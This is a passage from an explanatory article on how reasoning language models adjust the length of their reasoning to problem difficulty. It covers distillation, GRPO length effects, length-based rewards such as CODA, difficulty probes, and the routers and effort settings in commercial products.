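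Distilled models can still adapt. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average response length of the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-7B followed the number of steps almost perfectly (0.99), though the smallest distilled model did much worse on language and code questions. Distillation seems to preserve the tendency to write more when a problem requires more work, at least in the larger distilled models, but to lose some of the finer agreement with human times. It may also affect which steps a model takes, since on code DeepSeek-R1-7B compared solutions and checked edge cases far less often than the Qwen3 models did.

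A student model also picks up a general level of wordiness. In *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a Qwen model on 300 problems with traces of about 1,500 tokens, and another on equally difficult problems with traces of about 12,000 tokens. The table shows the average number of tokens each copy then used on MATH500.

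| Training traces | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 tokens | 2,148 | 8,247 |
| 12,000 tokens | 4,716 | 15,695 |

The longer training traces roughly doubled both figures. Shen and colleagues also made long examples by putting two unrelated, easier problems in one prompt. Training on these worked about as well as training on single difficult problems. Both versions of the larger model solved 33.3% of AIME 2024. A model can thus learn to reason at length from examples whose length is a poor guide to how hard each problem is.

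### Rewarding correct answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning, even though it was rewarded only for correctness and format. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length late in training, response length and accuracy both jumped. The finished R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems from 2024 mathematics contests and more than 18,000 on the hardest, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

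To see how such a reward affects length, think of a response as a series of decisions. A response of 1,000 tokens contains 999 decisions to continue and one to stop. Training makes all of these more likely if the attempt has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, add up these pushes over the $N$ attempts at a problem:

$$\Phi = \sum_i (\ell_i - 2)\,A_i = \sum_i \ell_i A_i = N\sigma\,(\bar{\ell}_{\text{right}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{wrong}})$$

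$A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$ and $\ell_i$ its length. The 2 drops out because the advantages in a group add up to zero. $\bar{\ell}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{\ell}_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average lengths of correct and incorrect attempts, and $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is the share of attempts that are correct. If $\Phi$ is positive, training pushes towards longer responses. Here are two invented problems with 16 attempts each:

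| Problem | Correct attempts | Average length, correct | Average length, incorrect | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 | 800 | 1,400 | −4,200 |
| Hard | 4 | 6,000 | 5,000 | +6,900 |

Training shortens responses to the easy problem and lengthens responses to the hard one, although the calculation doesn't reward length on hard problems as such. Success rates of 75% and 25% give the same $\sigma$, so the opposite effects come entirely from which attempts were longer.

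The same network answers both problems, so it can follow both pushes only if the length of its reasoning depends on something that differs between them. That could be an estimate of difficulty, the topic, or whether a check has just succeeded. The reward doesn't favour any of these over the others as long as the answers are correct.

Wrong attempts at a question are usually longer than right ones, so training with this formula should shorten responses, yet R1-Zero's responses grew longer. Perhaps short attempts failed more often early in training, before the model had learned to check its work.

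How the training algorithm weights tokens may also contribute. Han and colleagues give every token in the group equal weight, but a common version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) averages over the tokens of each response. Each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer then gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one. As *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains, this favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the incorrect ones. If wrong answers grow for this reason, average length will rise with difficulty simply because hard problems have more wrong answers, even if the extra tokens never help.

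Other technical choices in training also affect output length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) compares training runs that differ only in how the algorithm combines the tokens' contributions, and output length grew differently between them. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) points out that developers often remove problems that a model always solves, because these provide no signal, and that removing them biases training towards longer output.

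### Putting length into the reward

The obvious way to shorten a model's reasoning is to penalize length in the training reward. He et al. trained Qwen3 models with the reward $r = y - L/L_{\max}$, where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the length of the reasoning. Qwen3-4B's responses got shorter at first without losing accuracy. Then the average length rose again, mostly because wrong responses were getting longer. The researchers suspect that the constant length penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. When they added the length term instead of subtracting it, responses got longer, but the later growth came with more repetition.

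GRPO can greatly magnify a small length penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are correct and their lengths are spread evenly from 500 to 700 tokens. With a reward for correctness alone, every advantage is zero. Adding the length penalty gives the shortest attempt an advantage of about +1.6, however small the penalty is. That is nearly as much as a correct attempt gets on a problem where only four of the 16 succeed. The same thing happens when all 16 attempts are wrong, so the model also learns to make its wrong attempts shorter.

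He et al. decide whether to reward or penalise length for each question by comparing the accuracy of the shorter half of the attempts with that of the longer half. They reward length if the longer half was more accurate, penalise it if the shorter half was, and otherwise do neither. The method requires no measure of difficulty. On one recent contest, it raised accuracy by up to four percentage points over plain GRPO.

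### CODA: a reward that depends on the success rate

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, do make difficulty part of the reward. For each question $q$, the model writes 16 attempts, and the share that are correct, $s_q$, measures how easy the question currently is for that model. Two "gates" then determine whether length should count against a response or in its favour:

$$w_q^{\text{easy}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s_q - 0.75}{0.25}\right) \qquad w_q^{\text{hard}} = \max\left(0, \frac{0.25 - s_q}{0.25}\right)$$

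The easy gate opens when more than three quarters of the attempts succeed, and the hard gate when fewer than a quarter do. The reward for attempt $i$ is:

$$r_i = y_i\left(1 + \left(0.2\,w_q^{\text{hard}} - 0.2\,w_q^{\text{easy}}\right)\,S(z_i)\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $z_i$ is its length in standard deviations above or below the average for that question. The function $S(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts $z_i$ to a number between 0 and 1.

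Suppose the model solves an easy problem on 15 of 16 attempts and a hard one on 2 of 16. The easy problem has $s_q = 0.9375$, so its easy gate is 0.75. The hard problem has $s_q = 0.125$, so its hard gate is 0.5. The next table gives the rewards for a short attempt (one standard deviation below the average length) and a long one (one standard deviation above).

| Problem | Short and correct | Long and correct | Wrong |
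|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Hard | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0 |

Correctness matters far more than length in both cases. A wrong answer gets no reward, so the model can't get the bonus just by writing more. When Wu and colleagues gave the bonus for wrong answers too, responses became much longer and no more accurate. CODA also subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences in length aren't magnified. Unlike plain GRPO, it encourages shorter answers to problems the model always solves. It doesn't push the model toward longer or shorter answers when every attempt fails.

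The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on 40,000 mathematics problems. These are the results for the middle size, with 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, CODA | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school problems) | 812 | 203 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 825 | 311 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| MATH | 2,270 | 1,700 | 87.8% | 87.6% |
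| AMC 2023 | 5,022 | 4,159 | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,077 | 8,023 | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 7,389 | 7,275 | 22.1% | 22.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 571 | 139 | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 3,399 | 2,047 | 47.1% | 47.2% |

CODA's traces on AIME 2024 are about 40 times as long as those on SVAMP, compared with 10 times for GRPO. The ratio is larger entirely because CODA writes less on easy problems. On the two AIME sets, it used slightly fewer tokens than GRPO, although Wu and colleagues describe it as giving more tokens to hard problems.

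In another of their experiments, with the penalty on easy problems but no bonus on hard ones, traces on AIME 2024 shrank to 6,548 tokens and accuracy fell to 27.5%. Few AIME problems are easy enough for this model to trigger the penalty, so the brevity it learned on easy problems must have carried over to hard ones. With the bonus alone, traces grew to 8,635 tokens. The bonus therefore seems mainly to offset this effect, a correction the model wouldn't need if it cleanly separated easy problems from hard ones.

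### Who decides, and when?

CODA measures difficulty only during training. The finished model runs without the 16 attempts or the gates, so it relies on what it learned. DAST, a 2025 method, also acts during training. It turns each question's difficulty into a token budget and adjusts the length penalty accordingly.

In ARM, an earlier project that shares some authors with CODA, the model starts each response by picking a format, either a direct answer, a short explanation, code or long reasoning. This choice is easier to study because it is visible, it comes before the work, and we can compare it with how the model would have done in the other formats.

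*DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small separate probe to decide how much the model should deliberate, without retraining the model. The probe reads the model's hidden state after the question and picks one of three settings, each with its own prompt and token limit. Questions it labels normal get the full limit, easy ones get 40% of it, and hard ones get 50%. The researchers reason that the model will probably fail the hard questions anyway, so it should fail quickly. The method cut token use by up to 22.4% with similar or better accuracy.

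CODA rewards longer reasoning on hard problems, while DiffAdapt cuts it short. Both can be sensible, since CODA gives its bonus only when some attempts succeed, and DiffAdapt is meant to limit wasted reasoning on problems that look hopeless. Even a perfect measure of difficulty wouldn't determine which approach a model should take, so much of the policy comes from the designers.

### Judgement or the trainer's habit?

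*AdaThinking-E* (2026) objects that when developers explicitly train a model to choose whether to think, its choices reflect the trainer's intent rather than a genuine understanding of when to think. This objection applies only partly to CODA, which labels problems as hard based on the model's own failures, not its trainers' judgment. The labels change as the model improves, so the training signal reflects how hard a problem is for the model rather than for people. However, the trainers choose the thresholds and what to do on each side of them.

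From that signal, the model might learn to estimate its chance of answering correctly and adjust the length of its reasoning to match. Or it might learn that questions about apples and bottle caps get short answers. Both strategies would earn the same reward on the training problems, so the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns.

Tests on unfamiliar material should help tell these apart, but most of them measure how much answers shorten overall, not whether the model adapts to difficulty. *SmartThinker* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics that also gave shorter and more accurate answers to code and general-knowledge questions. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), a model's answers on GPQA became 51.0% shorter, and it skipped thinking on 31.3% of the questions. These results show that brevity transfers, but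 a model that shortened every answer by half would do just as well on this measure. To tell whether adaptation also transfers, we would need to know whether the 31.3% were the questions that thinking wouldn't have helped with.

CODA's results are slightly more informative. The model was trained only on mathematics, yet it used 76% fewer tokens on CommonsenseQA and only 40% fewer on GPQA, which is much harder. It may have been estimating difficulty, or responding to GPQA's long, technical wording. Failure rates alone don't explain the cuts, however. The model fails a fifth of the CommonsenseQA questions and only an eighth of the MATH problems, but it cut just 25% of the tokens on MATH. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA didn't fall, so the tokens cut there evidently weren't helping. The model may have learned something about where reasoning improves accuracy, or only to give short answers to short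 everyday questions.

Wu and colleagues also trained one version only on easy problems and another only on hard ones. They emphasise that the first kept its reasoning short on GSM8K and the second still reasoned at length on AIME 2025. Either result could come from a model that reasons at about the same length on every problem. Testing each version on the difficulty it wasn't trained on is a better test, for example checking whether the one trained only on easy problems still reasons at length on hard ones.

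A stronger experiment would reverse the gates by training a model to write more on easy mathematics problems and less on hard ones. The number of steps in a problem could not explain this pattern, and the model's earlier tendency to write more on hard problems would work against it. If the model then also wrote more on easy programming problems than on hard ones, the result would be difficult to explain without some general representation of difficulty that training had connected to length.

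### The setting, the router and the model

In commercial products, the user, the software around the model, and the model itself can all affect how much the model deliberates. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent each request to either a fast model or a reasoning model, based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and wording such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router partly on when users switched models themselves. Such a router may learn which requests people believe need more thought, which is closer to what people find difficult than to what the model finds difficult. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API choose the model and effort setting themselves.

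Anthropic first let developers set a maximum number of thinking tokens. In February 2026, it introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6. In this mode, the model determines whether to reason and for how long, and an effort setting makes it more or less likely to reason. Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted a token budget and had a "dynamic" option that let the model set the amount. Gemini 3 switched to a choice of thinking levels.

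In all these designs, the setting applies to a whole request or series of requests, and the model still distributes its effort within that. Changing the setting may not change the distribution much, and Hu and Wang think that training determines it. A label such as "high" also doesn't stand for a fixed amount of reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports that GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens than o3 did at high effort on SWE-bench Verified, while resolving more issues.

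Companies publish little about how token use varies with difficulty. The best-known figures, for GPT-5-Codex, come from OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, which sorts requests from OpenAI's own employees by tokens generated, not by difficulty. DeepSeek's figures for R1 are more useful because DeepSeek sorted problems by how often the model fails them.

Routers also make these products harder to study from outside. If ChatGPT answers a simple question at once and reasons for a minute about a hard one, the reasoning model may have adapted its effort, or the router may have sent the simple question to a different model.
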